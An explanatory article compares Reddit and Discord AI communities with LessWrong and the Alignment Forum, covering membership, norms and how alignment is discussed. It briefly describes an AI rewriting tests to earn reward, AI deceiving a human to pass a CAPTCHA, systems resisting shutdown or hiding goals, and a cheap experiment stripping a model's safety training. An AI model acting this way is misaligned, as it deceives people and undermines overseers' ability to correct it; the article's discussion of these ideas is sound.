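# How general-audience AI communities differ from LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

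## The communities and who takes part in them

The largest public forums for discussing artificial intelligence include subreddits, which are topic forums on Reddit such as r/singularity and r/ChatGPT, and public servers on the chat platform Discord. These are general-audience communities, where anyone can join and nobody expects newcomers to have read anything first. LessWrong and the Alignment Forum are small researcher forums, two linked websites where people who work on AI alignment post ideas and reply to one another, though LessWrong also has many members who do no research. All of these communities discuss the same AI systems, and often the same week's news, but they differ a good deal in what members already know and in what they reward.

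### Three concepts from alignment research

Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. For example, if a company trains a coding system by rewarding it whenever a program passes its tests, the system may learn to rewrite the tests. This earns the reward but leaves the program broken, which the company didn't intend.

In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave two further ideas their usual names. One is the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a system of almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. On this view, a machine could plan better than every human engineer and still have only one final goal, to increase the number of paperclips in the world. The thesis is about whether such a machine is possible, not how likely anyone is to build one.

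Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different final goals give reasons for the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. A robot that fetches coffee and a program that searches for new medicines have unrelated goals, but neither can finish its job if somebody turns it off, so each has a reason to prevent that. The argument doesn't assume that the machine is malicious or afraid of death. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made a similar argument in 2008. Combined with the idea that a very capable system could have a goal nobody intended, instrumental convergence leads to a classic worry in the field, that such a system could also have a reason to resist correction.

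### LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI safety theorist, founded LessWrong in 2009. Its stated purpose is to improve human reasoning and decision-making, and its members treat the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on how to think, as background reading. AI risk was among Yudkowsky's main concerns from the start, and the site has been a centre of argument about alignment for more than a decade.

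LessWrong's front page lists essays, many of them long, with threaded comments under each essay. Anyone can read them without an account. Members vote on posts and comments, and those with higher total scores, called karma, are easier to find.

The web analytics firm Similarweb estimated that LessWrong received close to 1.7 million visits a month in 2025. Far fewer people write there. In the two years around ChatGPT's release, from November 2021 to November 2023, 454 people wrote the 901 posts under the tags "ai-risk" and "alignment", and 1,622 people commented on them.

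The team behind LessWrong opened the Alignment Forum in 2018. Its stated purpose was to be a single hub for discussing how to align very powerful AI with human values. An older site, the Agent Foundations forum, had hosted highly technical discussion within one theoretical approach, and the team wanted researchers from rival approaches to talk to each other. The Alignment Forum is small by design, and in August 2021 only about 50 to 100 people could post without review. By then several hundred researchers had contributed roughly 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments.

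The two sites share a codebase and a database, so the Alignment Forum works much like a filtered view of LessWrong. Every Alignment Forum post also appears on LessWrong, marked with its origin, and any LessWrong member can comment on it there. The Alignment Forum shows a shorter discussion of the same post, limited to comments by Alignment Forum members and others that those members or administrators have selected. Alignment Forum members and administrators can also promote LessWrong posts to the Alignment Forum.

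### The general-audience communities

A subreddit is a page of posts. Each post has a title and a thread of replies, and may include text, a picture or a link. Readers vote posts up or down, and volunteer moderators write and enforce the subreddit's rules. Joining a subreddit adds its posts to a person's feed, but people can usually read and take part without joining.

That last point makes the size of these communities hard to state. Tubefilter (2025) reported that Reddit stopped displaying member counts in September 2025 and began showing visitors and contributions instead. Social Media Today quoted the company's explanation that member totals "have never fully reflected true engagement". Directories still publish the totals, which are best read as a count of everyone who has joined and not left.

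The subreddit r/singularity had about 4.0 million members in mid-2026, some 240,000 of whom had joined within the year, according to *About r/singularity*, a page in The Hive Index, a directory of online communities. It is named after a hypothetical moment when machines surpass human intelligence and civilisation changes radically as a result. Its short description covers that moment and "related topics", such as AI and human enhancement. A longer description adds that people should act deliberately to make sure the singularity benefits humanity, so the subreddit's stated purpose included something close to the alignment problem.

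r/ChatGPT has a narrower subject. It appeared on 1 December 2022, one day after the chatbot did, and its description in The Hive Index is a forum to discuss ChatGPT, "Not affiliated with OpenAI". r/OpenAI is also unofficial, though its description opens with the company's mission of safe AI that benefits everyone. The Hive Index's *5 Online Communities for OpenAI* gives it 2.8 million members. r/ArtificialInteligence, which has spelled its own name wrong throughout, once described itself as a gateway to the many sides of the AI community. Its newer tagline is "The high-signal hub for artificial intelligence!", and it has 2.0 million members according to The Hive Index's *12 Online Communities for GPT*.

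Post counts give a better idea of activity, and they rank these subreddits differently. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, collected every post they could find in four general AI subreddits between 30 November 2022 and 15 June 2026. They excluded posts whose author or text had been deleted or removed, and posts with fewer than five words of body text.

| Subreddit | Posts collected | Posts left after cleaning | Share left |
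|---|---|---|---|
| r/ChatGPT | 412,950 | 154,291 | 37% |
| r/ArtificialInteligence | 130,677 | 45,443 | 35% |
| r/OpenAI | 123,707 | 41,007 | 33% |
| r/singularity | 98,261 | 30,130 | 31% |

r/singularity has twice the membership of r/ArtificialInteligence and received a quarter fewer posts. The cleaning is informative as well. About two thirds of the posts fell out, which means that much of the traffic consists of pictures, bare links and things somebody took down. Even so, the volume is of another order from that of the researcher forums. r/ChatGPT received about 320 posts a day over the period, so it took in as many posts in a week as the Alignment Forum did in its first three years.

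A Discord server is a set of chat rooms, called channels, each on its own topic. Messages appear in the order people sent them rather than sorted by votes, so a good explanation scrolls out of sight within hours on a busy day. OpenAI's server, a space for developers and enthusiasts to share what they build with the company's models, had 852,000 members, according to The Hive Index.

### What surveys and post data show about members

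LessWrong's members have surveyed themselves on and off since 2009. The most recent results listed in LessWrong's *Surveys* index are from the 2024 survey and were published in March 2025. Another survey opened in December 2025.

The 2024 LessWrong survey had 279 respondents. Their median age was 31, about half lived in the United States, 78% were white and not Hispanic, and 92% gave their sex at birth as male. Seven in ten had at least a bachelor's degree, and 9% had a PhD. Some 58% worked or studied in some area of computing, but only 15% named AI as their field. While 41% had read all or nearly all of the Sequences, about a tenth had never opened them. The most common route to the site was Yudkowsky's long fan fiction *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which had brought in 22%.

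The survey question most relevant to a comparison with Reddit asked whether respondents considered themselves members of the AI alignment community. Of those who replied, 24% said yes, 29% said "sorta" and 47% said no, though all of them were keen enough to fill in a long questionnaire about LessWrong.

The survey's respondents are a committed core, so the results probably overstate how much a typical visitor has read. More than a quarter of them had written a post that reached the front page, which can't be true of the people behind 1.7 million monthly visits. The number of respondents also varied widely, from 3,083 in 2016 to 61 in 2020, 558 in 2023 and 279 in 2024. These swings reflect changes in publicity rather than readership, and the organiser of the 2024 survey admitted putting less effort into publicising it.

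Reddit has nothing equivalent, because posts don't record the writer's age or job. The best evidence comes from the posts themselves. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts from the subreddit's first three years, leaving out very short ones and those that drew almost no comments. The posts came from 89,346 accounts, or about one and a half posts per account. Most people who start a discussion on r/ChatGPT seem to do so only once or twice, which leaves little chance for a shared body of reading to build up.

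Requests for help on r/ChatGPT have come to resemble those of customers who already know a product. Dai and colleagues looked at 5,568 such requests and found that questions about how to use ChatGPT fell from 61% of them in January 2023 to 26% in November 2025, while complaints that it was not working as expected rose from 17% to 32%. Of the 86 recurring themes the researchers kept for analysis, 80 concerned either ordinary use and adoption of the product or emotional engagement with it, such as turning to it for mental health support. They had excluded themes about image generation and product releases, so the list doesn't cover the whole subreddit, but it suggests that r/ChatGPT is mainly about people's everyday use of a chatbot and their emotional engagement with it.

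Self-selection also distorts this picture, because people tend to post about what seems new to them or stirs strong feeling, and not about routine use. Posts about emotional attachment to ChatGPT rose steadily after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Yet companionship and social or emotional matters made up only 1.9% of messages to ChatGPT in a 2025 usage study that Dai and colleagues cite. They take the gap as a sign that message counts understate how much such conversations matter to people. It is equally a reason not to treat the subreddit as representative of ChatGPT's users, and they call its posters a "highly-imperfect proxy".

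Reddit's users as a whole skew young, male, white and educated, according to earlier research cited in the same study. LessWrong's survey respondents skew the same way, more strongly in some respects. Age and sex are therefore unlikely to explain much of any difference in how the communities argue. Occupation and shared reading seem more likely explanations, although nobody has asked both populations the same questions.

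### From lay to researcher

Most of these communities span much of the range from lay people to researchers. r/LocalLLaMA, for example, is about running large language models (LLMs) on one's own machine. It is named after LLaMA, a family of models from Meta whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) people can download. A short market profile, *r/LocalLLaMA*, describes its audience as developers, researchers and enthusiasts who want private models that work offline. Someone there who spends the weekend fitting a model onto a home graphics card has more practical knowledge of LLMs than many LessWrong members do, though the work doesn't require an opinion on theoretical questions about AI such as the orthogonality thesis.

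r/ControlProblem is nearly the reverse. The "control problem" is Bostrom's term for the difficulty of keeping control over a machine more intelligent than its makers, and Reddit users set the subreddit up to discuss exactly that. Its subject is therefore the Alignment Forum's subject, in the format of r/ChatGPT. A regular there may know the argument for instrumental convergence by heart and never have trained a model.

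A community can thus have plenty of technical skill and little familiarity with alignment, or the reverse. Its platform is also a weaker guide to who takes part than one might expect. EleutherAI, a group that builds and studies open language models, grew out of a public Discord server in 2020 and did much of its work in channels that any visitor could read. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other OpenAI leaders have taken questions from users on Reddit several times, as Dai and colleagues note. Only the Alignment Forum is clearly at the research end, and everything its members post there also appears on LessWrong, where the 47% who say alignment is not their community can read it.

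## What each community counts as a good contribution

Posts that suit LessWrong often look out of place on r/ChatGPT, and vice versa, partly because the two communities have different epistemic norms. These are shared expectations about how members should form, state, support and revise their beliefs. For example, expecting members to give sources for their figures is an epistemic norm, while a ban on swearing is a norm about manners.

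A community's written rules, what its members reward and what they actually do can differ. *ValueScope* (2024) modelled how a community's approval rises and falls with the amount of some quality in a comment, such as seriousness, and took the peak of the curve as the behaviour that community likes best. On r/askscience, where the public puts questions to scientists, approval peaked for serious comments, which fits the subreddit's rule against memes and jokes. Rules and rewards don't always match, since most subreddits reward jokes but hardly any require them. Members can also reward behaviour they don't practise, for example by upvoting other people's admissions of error for years without ever making one.

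### LessWrong's written norms

LessWrong's lead administrator wrote a *New User's Guide* that explains the site's purpose and how members should argue. Its central idea is that rationality is a property of how people reason, not of any particular conclusion. One way of reasoning is more rational than another if it more often leads to true beliefs and good decisions.

The aim of an argument is to find out what is true, whoever turns out to have been right, so members should express uncertainty as a number. Instead of "extremely unlikely", which might mean one in twenty to one reader and one in a million to another, they would say 1% or lower. People can also check numbers later, though only over many forecasts, because a 1% event does sometimes happen. Members should try to say what would change their minds and acknowledge when an opponent makes a convincing point, and the custom is to applaud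 anyone who says "oops".

Newcomers should also address existing arguments. They may dispute a majority position, but they should show where the existing case for it goes wrong, and moderators may reject a first post that argues the question from scratch. The standard is higher for newcomers who write about AI. This norm takes more work to follow than others, such as stating probabilities, because there is so much to read. The Sequences originally ran to about 700 posts, and even the short selection for beginners has 50.

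Most of these norms are customs rather than rules. The guide lists three rules, which forbid using fake accounts to upvote oneself, opening new accounts to escape the moderators, and asking people for votes. It also links to two essays on good argument, with a note that neither is official. The distinction between custom and rule is less clear for newcomers, though, because moderators judge a first post partly on whether it shows the site's way of reasoning.

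The administrator concedes that members don't always succeed and that LessWrong isn't entirely unique. A footnote lists two Reddit forums with similar aims: Explain Like I'm Five, where people ask for simple explanations, and Change My View, where they post an opinion and invite others to argue against it.

### Written rules on Reddit

Each subreddit's moderators write their own rules. Leibmann, Weld and colleagues (2025) collected 67,545 unique rules from 5,225 communities for *Reddit Rules and Rulers*. A handful of AI and art subreddits show how little some of these rules have in common with LessWrong's guide.

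r/MyBoyfriendIsAI is for people in relationships with chatbots. According to *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), its moderators admit only adults and require posts to be at least 95% human-written, except in certain threads. They also ban discussion of whether AI is sentient, because such talk "tends to derail what the community is about". On LessWrong, a careful post about AI sentience would be an ordinary contribution. The moderators of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI needn't think the question is silly to keep it out. Their members come to talk about their relationships, and a dispute over whether the partner has any feelings could take over every thread.

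r/aiArt, a subreddit for AI-generated pictures, forbids members to question whether somebody used AI to make an image. *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* (2026), a study of how creative communities discuss generative AI, gives this as an example of a rule specific to AI forums. The question sounds like a plain request for information, but on a subreddit devoted to AI art it probably comes across as a sneer. r/painting and r/drawing have no explicit ban on AI posts. Their rules instead prohibit low-effort questions such as "What style is this?", which people often suspect of being a way to gather training material for AI models.

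r/accelerate began as a pro-AI alternative to more sceptical forums such as r/singularity and r/futurology, according to the Latin Times. A shared attitude to AI is therefore part of the reason it exists, whereas LessWrong's guide leaves the conclusion open, at least on paper. Enthusiasm has its limits even on r/accelerate. In 404 Media's *Pro-AI Subreddit Bans 'Uptick' of Users Who Suffer from AI Delusions*, the moderators described banning over 100 people who believed they had made an incredible discovery, or had created or become a god.

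*Modeling Group Socialization in Online Communities* (2026) grades subreddits by how strict they are about comments. As a rule of thumb, it counts a community as strict if comments there must serve a narrow purpose or meet a high standard of quality. It puts r/AskReddit in the lowest group because that subreddit has almost no rules beyond Reddit's general code of manners, and r/autism in the middle, partly because it has rules about factual accuracy. By the same test, LessWrong and r/MyBoyfriendIsAI would probably both count as strict, LessWrong for its standard of quality and r/MyBoyfriendIsAI for its narrow purpose.

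### What members reward

*Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values* (2024) looked for the qualities that highly upvoted comments share across 80 subreddits. Humour and being relatable were among them in at least 60 of the 80, in both 2016 and 2022. Concision was as widespread in 2016 but not in 2022. These results are about Reddit in general, and individual subreddits can differ, as r/askscience does.

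*The Singularity Is Becoming a Deployment Problem*, from a small newsletter called The Lurk Report, gives a rough count of one month of activity on r/singularity. Robotics was the most active subject, with 26 posts that drew more than 48,000 upvotes and 8,700 comments, or about 1,800 upvotes and 330 comments each. One thread was about a half-marathon for robots, and such posts probably do well because people can enjoy them without any background reading. One newsletter's count of a single month is thin evidence, however.

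The evidence on AI subreddits more broadly covers what people post, which is only an indirect sign of what readers reward. Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues (2025), in *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?*, sorted 230,576 posts from 39 AI subreddits by whether the writer expressed trust or distrust in generative AI, and on what grounds. Most of those who expressed either relied on their own experience of using it. Very few cited discussions on social media, whereas LessWrong expects newcomers to start from what other members have already argued. Another 41% of posts expressed neither trust nor distrust, and many of these passed on news or announcements.

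Only 1% of posts expressed both trust and distrust. That figure is too low, because the language model that sorted the posts missed most of the mixed ones in a test, but the share was still only 3% among the 2,227 posts labelled by hand. Nearly every post that took a position expressed only trust or only distrust, which is very different from a custom of stating confidence as a probability, such as "60%". This isn't a measure of overconfidence, since someone can have a firm opinion and still be careful about evidence.

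What r/ChatGPT members think worth posting has also changed. Dai and colleagues found that predictions about future AI, a staple of LessWrong, fell substantially on r/ChatGPT between 2022 and 2025, as did discussions of how LLMs represent knowledge. They attribute the decline to ChatGPT having become an ordinary product whose improvements people take for granted.

### What these forums are for

People go to these subreddits for different things than they would go to a research forum for, and they judge a contribution by whether it provides those things. The differences described here therefore shouldn't be read as a list of Reddit's shortcomings.

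One quality that r/ChatGPT users value in a contribution is speed. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and withdrew GPT-4o, which many users were fond of. Over the following week, the posts that Dai and colleagues collected from r/ChatGPT averaged about 700 a day, up from the usual 125. More than a quarter of them expressed anger at the new version, unhappiness at losing GPT-4o, or alarm about missing conversations. A user whose chat history has vanished wants to know within the hour whether the fault is at OpenAI's end, and a dozen replies of "same here" will answer that sooner than an essay would.

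Answers to technical questions are judged in a similar way, by whether they fix the problem. Pessianzadeh and colleagues conclude that most users care about whether generative AI works, and much less about the fairness and accountability questions that occupy policymakers. They also warn that an answer can look acceptable but contain errors that nobody notices in everyday use. "It worked for me" is therefore poor evidence that a legal summary is accurate, even though it is good evidence that a login problem is fixed, because a user can see that a page has loaded but can't see that a summary has left out a clause.

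Some people come to r/ChatGPT for company. Among posts there about using the chatbot as a therapist, 20% were also personal stories about its good effects, compared with 1.8% of all posts. Someone who writes that ChatGPT helped them through a bad month is unlikely to want a reply asking how confident they are in that claim.

Support forums also show that a comment can superficially meet a community's expectations and still be bad. If a poster asks to hear from somebody who has been through withdrawal, for example, a well-phrased AI reply doesn't answer the request. *Follow the Rules (or Not)* (2026) examined AI-generated replies in subreddits about recovery from opioid misuse. The researchers warned that some AI-generated text superficially follows local norms in places where it doesn't belong, which can put the person asking at risk. They suggested a label to discourage AI replies to posts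 that ask for lived experience or medical expertise, or that involve high-risk situations.

Some posts in general-audience communities are purely playful. *Interrogating AI* (2024), a study of early posts on r/ChatGPT, treated playful use, in which people enjoy the exchange for its own sake, as a separate category.

### One forecast, written four ways

Suppose somebody believes that human-level AI will probably arrive by the end of 2030. The following posts are made up, but each follows the norms and habits of the community it is for. On LessWrong, the claim might look like this:

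> I put 60% on human-level AI by the end of 2030. By that I mean a system that can do any job a person can do from a laptop, for less than the person's wages. I'm watching whether, by the end of 2028, a model can run a small online shop for three months without help. I'd go up to 80% if one can and drop to 30% if none can. The best argument against me is that a shop is much easier to run than most businesses, and I don't have a full answer to it. Last year I said 40%. I was wrong to put so much weight on how badly models handled long tasks.

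On r/singularity it could be a link to a news story with a short comment:

> Lab chief moves human-level AI forecast from 2035 to 2030. Remember when people laughed at this sub for saying that?

On r/ChatGPT it would probably come with a screenshot:

> It planned my sister's whole wedding in ten minutes and then put the groom at the children's table. I'm calling human-level AI by 2030. Is anyone else's doing this?

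And on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI:

> We were talking about 2030, when AI is supposed to be as clever as people. He said he'd still let me win at Scrabble. I've been smiling about it all day.

The LessWrong version is the longest and the least fun, but a reader can do more with it. LessWrong members expect each other to know conservation of expected evidence, the rule that a person's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to have later, weighted by how likely each outcome is. If q is the chance that a model will run a shop alone for three months by the end of 2028, then 0.6 = 0.8q + 0.3(1 − q), which gives q = 0.6. So the writer has also committed to a 60% chance of that happening, perhaps without noticing. A reader who thinks 60% is far too high now knows exactly where they disagree with the writer.

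None of the other three posts allows that. The r/singularity version links to a source, which the LessWrong version doesn't. The r/ChatGPT version reports a real success and a real failure by the system, and might draw fifty similar reports by evening. The last post is barely a forecast. Its writer wants to share a nice moment, and a reply disputing the date would miss the point.

### How members behave

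Zhang and colleagues tested whether users of AI subreddits are mostly rude to each other, as Reddit users are commonly thought to be. They collected 931,640 posts from 25 subreddits, of which about 335,600 were left after cleaning. The subreddits were the four general communities, including r/ChatGPT, and 21 that exist to support, oppose or debate AI, such as r/DefendingAIArt, r/antiai and r/aiwars.

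The researchers counted a post as toxic if it was "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" in a way likely to make somebody leave the discussion. This definition comes from Perspective, a Google tool for scoring online comments. Harsh criticism of an AI company didn't count unless it turned rude or insulting. Three members of the team labelled 766 posts by hand and used them to test ten automatic detectors. The best was the language model GPT-5.4-mini, which caught 79% of the posts the humans had labelled toxic. Of the posts it flagged, the humans had also labelled 73% toxic. The team then used it to label the full set.

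| Type of subreddit | Posts labelled | Share toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-AI (4) | 14,433 | 35.6% |
| Anti-AI (15) | 41,447 | 29.1% |
| Both sides present (2) | 8,896 | 24.7% |
| All 21 devoted to the conflict | 64,776 | 30.0% |
| General AI communities (4) | 270,869 | 4.4% |

The gap between 30.0% and 4.4% remains when each subreddit counts equally (26.3% and 4.4%), so one or two very large forums don't explain it. The differences between the pro-AI, anti-AI and mixed groups were not statistically significant.

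Two thirds of toxic posts in pro-AI subreddits attacked people who oppose AI, while two thirds of those in the general communities attacked AI systems or the companies that make them. About 1.4% of all posts in the general communities were toxic towards anyone or anything else. So the idea that people on Reddit mainly insult each other over AI fits the subreddits set up for that fight much better than it fits r/singularity or r/ChatGPT.

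These figures cover only the titles and text of posts. They exclude replies, where much of the arguing happens, and posts that moderators had already removed, so the rate of rudeness members encounter may well be higher than 4.4%. Zhang and colleagues also didn't measure LessWrong, so their study doesn't support a direct comparison with Reddit. A low rate of rudeness also wouldn't show that people reason well, since a polite post can be entirely wrong.

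Some LessWrong members find fault with discussions there even when they contain no insults. One alignment researcher who posts on the site wrote that people often seem to rehearse impressive reasons for what they already believed, that comment threads don't often change beliefs that matter, and that many threads felt like people explaining why they weren't idiots. Another researcher, who had been arguing with the first about whether an AI system might pretend to share its designers' goals, replied that this was to be expected. Both had spent years on the question, so a few short comments shouldn't sway either of them. The second researcher also thought LessWrong was clearly better than Twitter, where petty jibes did well.

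About a year later the first researcher rejected that defence. In early 2022, two weeks of argument, mostly written in shared documents, had overturned a view of alignment that the researcher had built up over four years. Another assumption, behind thousands of hours of work, had been overturned in about ten minutes. If written words can do that, the shortness of comments doesn't explain why comment threads so rarely change anyone's mind. The researcher's explanation was that people put a lot of effort into not looking wrong, and that LessWrong makes this worse by drawing attention to who agrees with whom.

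This is one person's testimony, so it can't show how common the problem is. But it fits with the fact that the biggest change of mind in the story happened in documents that few people read and nobody voted on.

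## Alignment concepts and technical arguments in each community

Someone who reads LessWrong's AI posts for a month will very probably come across instrumental convergence, often in an argument about systems that nobody has built yet. r/LocalLLaMA also has plenty of technical argument, but most of it is about getting a model to run well. A reader of r/ChatGPT may see little of either kind of argument. The communities also differ in how people support their claims, which may be with conceptual arguments, experiments, news reports, appeals to experts or their own experience.

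### Abstract and tangible risk on LessWrong

The most detailed measurement of LessWrong's AI discussion covers 884 posts under the tags "ai-risk" and "alignment", from the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release, ending in November 2023. The researchers first used software to group the posts and comments into 108 topics, then picked two whose activity seemed to change around the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. They read 20 highly upvoted posts and comments from those two topics, then studied six more posts closely.

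The study found two kinds of concern in the posts, abstract and tangible. Abstract posts used philosophical arguments and were about future threats from the AI itself, such as a superintelligence with the wrong goal. Tangible posts relied on demonstrations and were about people misusing existing systems, for instance to write malware.

One of the tangible posts reports an experiment that cost less than $200, so a sceptical reader could repeat it. The experiment used one graphics card to undo the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open model from Meta. The altered model kept its useful abilities and stopped refusing harmful requests.

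One abstract post is about a plan picked at random from all the plans anyone could write down that would achieve some superhumanly ambitious technological goal. The author claimed that carrying out such a plan would very probably kill everyone, so the danger comes from the plans themselves, whether or not an AI is self-aware. No obvious experiment would settle this. The argument depends on whether random plans are a good guide to the plans a trained system would choose, which a sceptic would probably dispute.

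To measure how common each kind was, the researchers wrote 32 example sentences for abstract risk and 32 for tangible risk. They used a small language model to convert the posts and sentences into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then calculated how similar they were. A post's score for each kind of risk was 70% its similarity to the closest example and 30% its average similarity to all 32. The researchers labeled each post with the kind of risk that had the higher score.

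The researchers tested this classifier on 40 posts they had labelled by hand, with three people judging each post and then agreeing on an answer. The classifier was right on 34 of them (85%). The judges' initial labels agreed about 80% of the time, so the classifier did roughly as well as anyone could expect. Because the test was small, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 93%.

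Posts leaning towards tangible risks rose from 28.5% of the total in the year before ChatGPT to 39.5% in the year after, so about three in five still leaned towards abstract risks. A stricter analysis kept only the 55% of posts with the most certain labels and measured how far each leaned towards one kind of risk. The average shifted towards tangible risk by 0.41 standard deviations after ChatGPT and by 0.29 after GPT-4. The GPT-4 result is weaker because it lost statistical significance when the researchers required still more certainty.

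The researchers concluded that most authors wrote about both kinds of risk and that the site hadn't split into two camps. Their main evidence was an overlap of 94%, which is hard to believe because the average author in the data wrote only two posts. The overlap fell to 2.3% among posts that were clearly about one kind of risk or the other.

At least one of the example sentences for tangible risk mentions ChatGPT by name, so posts written after its release may have scored as more tangible partly because they contain the word. Readers can't tell from the published figures how much of the rise this explains. A before-and-after comparison also can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from everything else that happened in AI during 2023.

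All of this describes older posts, and nobody seems to have repeated the count on newer ones. The two categories are also dated, because they assume that existing systems are dangerous only when people misuse them. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) notes that researchers who worry about an AI takeover often do experiments on current systems. A post reporting that an existing model had tried to avoid being shut down would fit both categories, because its subject is abstract and its evidence is tangible.

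### Technical argument on Reddit

For *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments written on r/LocalLLaMA between March 2023 and January 2025. They used software to sort the posts by topic, then closely read more than 120 of the busier threads.

The topics are mostly practical. They include 905 posts on how to word instructions to a model and 572 on letting a model look things up in a collection of documents. Another 476 are about quantisation, which means storing a model's numbers less precisely so that it fits on a smaller machine. Quantisation can make a model worse, and r/LocalLLaMA members wanted to know by how much. When one member posted test results, others added their own, until the thread covered 8-bit, 6-bit, 5-bit and 4-bit versions.

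People on r/LocalLLaMA are also quick to question other people's numbers. When somebody posted impressive benchmark scores, experienced members asked whether the poster had picked favourable tasks, and some reported that highly praised models had failed tests they ran themselves. One member calculated that processing 8 billion tokens (short pieces of text) at home cost $20 in electricity, compared with $400 through the cheapest online service. On narrow questions like these, the standard of evidence can be higher than in much of the argument on LessWrong, because anyone with the right hardware can check the claims.

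Lee and colleagues also labelled what members said in threads about open models and why people use them. Open source came up 314 times, tinkering 284 times, cost 144 times, censorship 34 times and risk 20 times. There was no category for alignment. These counts suggest that alignment wasn't central to how members thought about open models. They don't measure how often the whole subreddit discusses alignment, because the researchers had selected the threads for other purposes.

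Members who discussed safety tended to see it as something that companies and governments impose. Some thought large companies used safety rules to shut out competition. Others argued that scammers would keep scamming with or without LLMs, or that a ban would drive people from trusted download sites to a black market full of tampered files. These are serious arguments about misuse, but someone could accept all of them and still worry about a system that pursues a goal nobody intended.

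*Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* compared 13 subreddits devoted to particular AI tools, including r/ChatGPT and r/midjourney, with general creative communities. Discussion of practical skills was especially prominent in the tool subreddits, while the creative communities discussed a broader mix of questions about AI. Pessianzadeh and colleagues found that people who say they trust or distrust generative AI mostly cite their own use of it as evidence.

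People can also discuss questions close to alignment in practical terms, without the usual vocabulary. OpenClaw is software for running AI agents on a person's own machine, where they carry out tasks with little supervision. Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post and humans mostly watch. Each has a subreddit that became active on 30 January 2026. *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examines 865 posts and 1,868 comments from the two subreddits, up to 6 February. The researchers combined these into 698 threads and used software to find three topics, which one analyst labeled.

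| Main topic of thread | r/openclaw | r/moltbook |
|---|---|---|
| Human control and oversight | 54.6% | 20.1% |
| Giving tasks to agents | 34.6% | 0.9% |
| Reliability and the risk of failure | 10.9% | 79.0% |

The two distributions differ by 0.42 on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Shi and DiFranzo found that people in both subreddits were concerned with human control but meant different things by it. On r/openclaw, it was about what an agent had permission to do, how much it could spend and whether its owner could undo a mistake. On r/moltbook, it was more about who was responsible for an agent's posts and whether anyone should trust them.

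The topic labels are less convincing than the difference. Nearly four fifths of r/moltbook threads were grouped under reliability, yet Shi and DiFranzo describe that subreddit as mainly concerned with trust and legitimacy. They based the description partly on a separate analysis of r/moltbook, which produced different topics. The data also cover only about a week, when almost everyone was new.

### How often alignment comes up

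Nobody seems to have published a count of how often terms such as "alignment" or "instrumental convergence" appear across the large AI subreddits. The nearest thing is a count of themes in two smaller ones, r/AIDangers, which is about the risks of AI, and r/ChatbotAddiction, where people discuss compulsive chatbot use. For *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026) collected 2,428 posts from the two subreddits. They used LLMs to help develop 14 themes and to assign each post a main one.

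Zhu and colleagues' breakdown covers 1,185 posts, of which 146 (12.3%) came under "Alignment, Existential and Agentic Risks" and another 72 were about technical safety and engineering. The largest group, 457 posts (38.6%), was about addiction, relapse, coping and mental health. If all of those came from r/ChatbotAddiction and everything else came from r/AIDangers, alignment and related risks would be the main theme of about a fifth of r/AIDangers posts. This estimate is rough because they don't give separate figures for each subreddit and list checking by human experts as future work.

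Even a fifth is a fairly small share for a subreddit about the dangers of AI. The share is probably far lower in large general communities such as r/ChatGPT, where people seem mostly to discuss how they use the product day to day or how they engage with it emotionally.

In the posts Zhu and colleagues studied, people supported their concerns about AI in several ways. One person worried that if an AI's reward depended on human feedback, it might find it easier to alter the humans than to please them. This conceptual argument would fit in on the Alignment Forum. Another person cited a reported experiment in which GPT-4 got a human to solve a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep bots out) by falsely claiming to have a disability. A third was "genuinely terrified" after hearing experts talk about AI risk. Others compared humanity's position to that of livestock.

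### What people mean by "alignment"

A simple word count could be misleading anyway, because "alignment" has several meanings. Jha and colleagues identify three among researchers alone:

- **Task reliability.** An AI is aligned if it does what people want it to do. A chatbot that invents a court case for a lawyer is misaligned in this sense.
- **Social judiciousness.** An AI is misaligned if its outputs create, perpetuate or worsen undesirable trends in society. A recommendation system might maximise clicks exactly as its owner wished and still be misaligned because it polarises people.
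- **Takeover avoidance.** An AI is misaligned if it "optimizes for undesirable effects in the real world". The main fear is a very capable system that pursues its own objective and hides it until people can no longer interfere.

The last meaning is the closest to LessWrong's usual concern and also seems to be the oldest. Jha and colleagues trace the phrase "AI alignment" to research on that problem around 2016, and say academics and industry researchers began using it over the following years.

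Progress on one kind of alignment can make another kind harder. A model that makes fewer things up is more reliable and spreads less misinformation, so it is better aligned by the first two definitions. However, someone worried about an AI takeover may see a more competent system as more dangerous unless its developers also add specific safeguards. Two people could therefore agree on everything a new model does and still disagree about whether it is an advance in alignment.

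On general-audience forums, "alignment" can also refer to a company's content rules. This use has some basis in industry research. OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, described models that produce untruthful, toxic or unhelpful text as "not aligned with their users". A user whose chatbot refuses to write a violent scene may well conclude that alignment is whatever makes it refuse. Members of r/LocalLLaMA called content filters paternalistic, and one compared a restricted model to "a dull knife that can't cut". Many of them preferred "uncensored" versions, which people make by retraining an open model to refuse less.

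The complaint that a model is "too aligned" hardly makes sense under LessWrong's usual meaning of alignment, because a system can't be too good at pursuing the goals people intended for it. If alignment means content rules, it is an ordinary complaint about a chatbot that won't help with a horror story. The confusion comes partly from the standard definition, which refers to what designers *or* users intend. An uncensored model may do what its user wants even though its original designers tried to prevent it.

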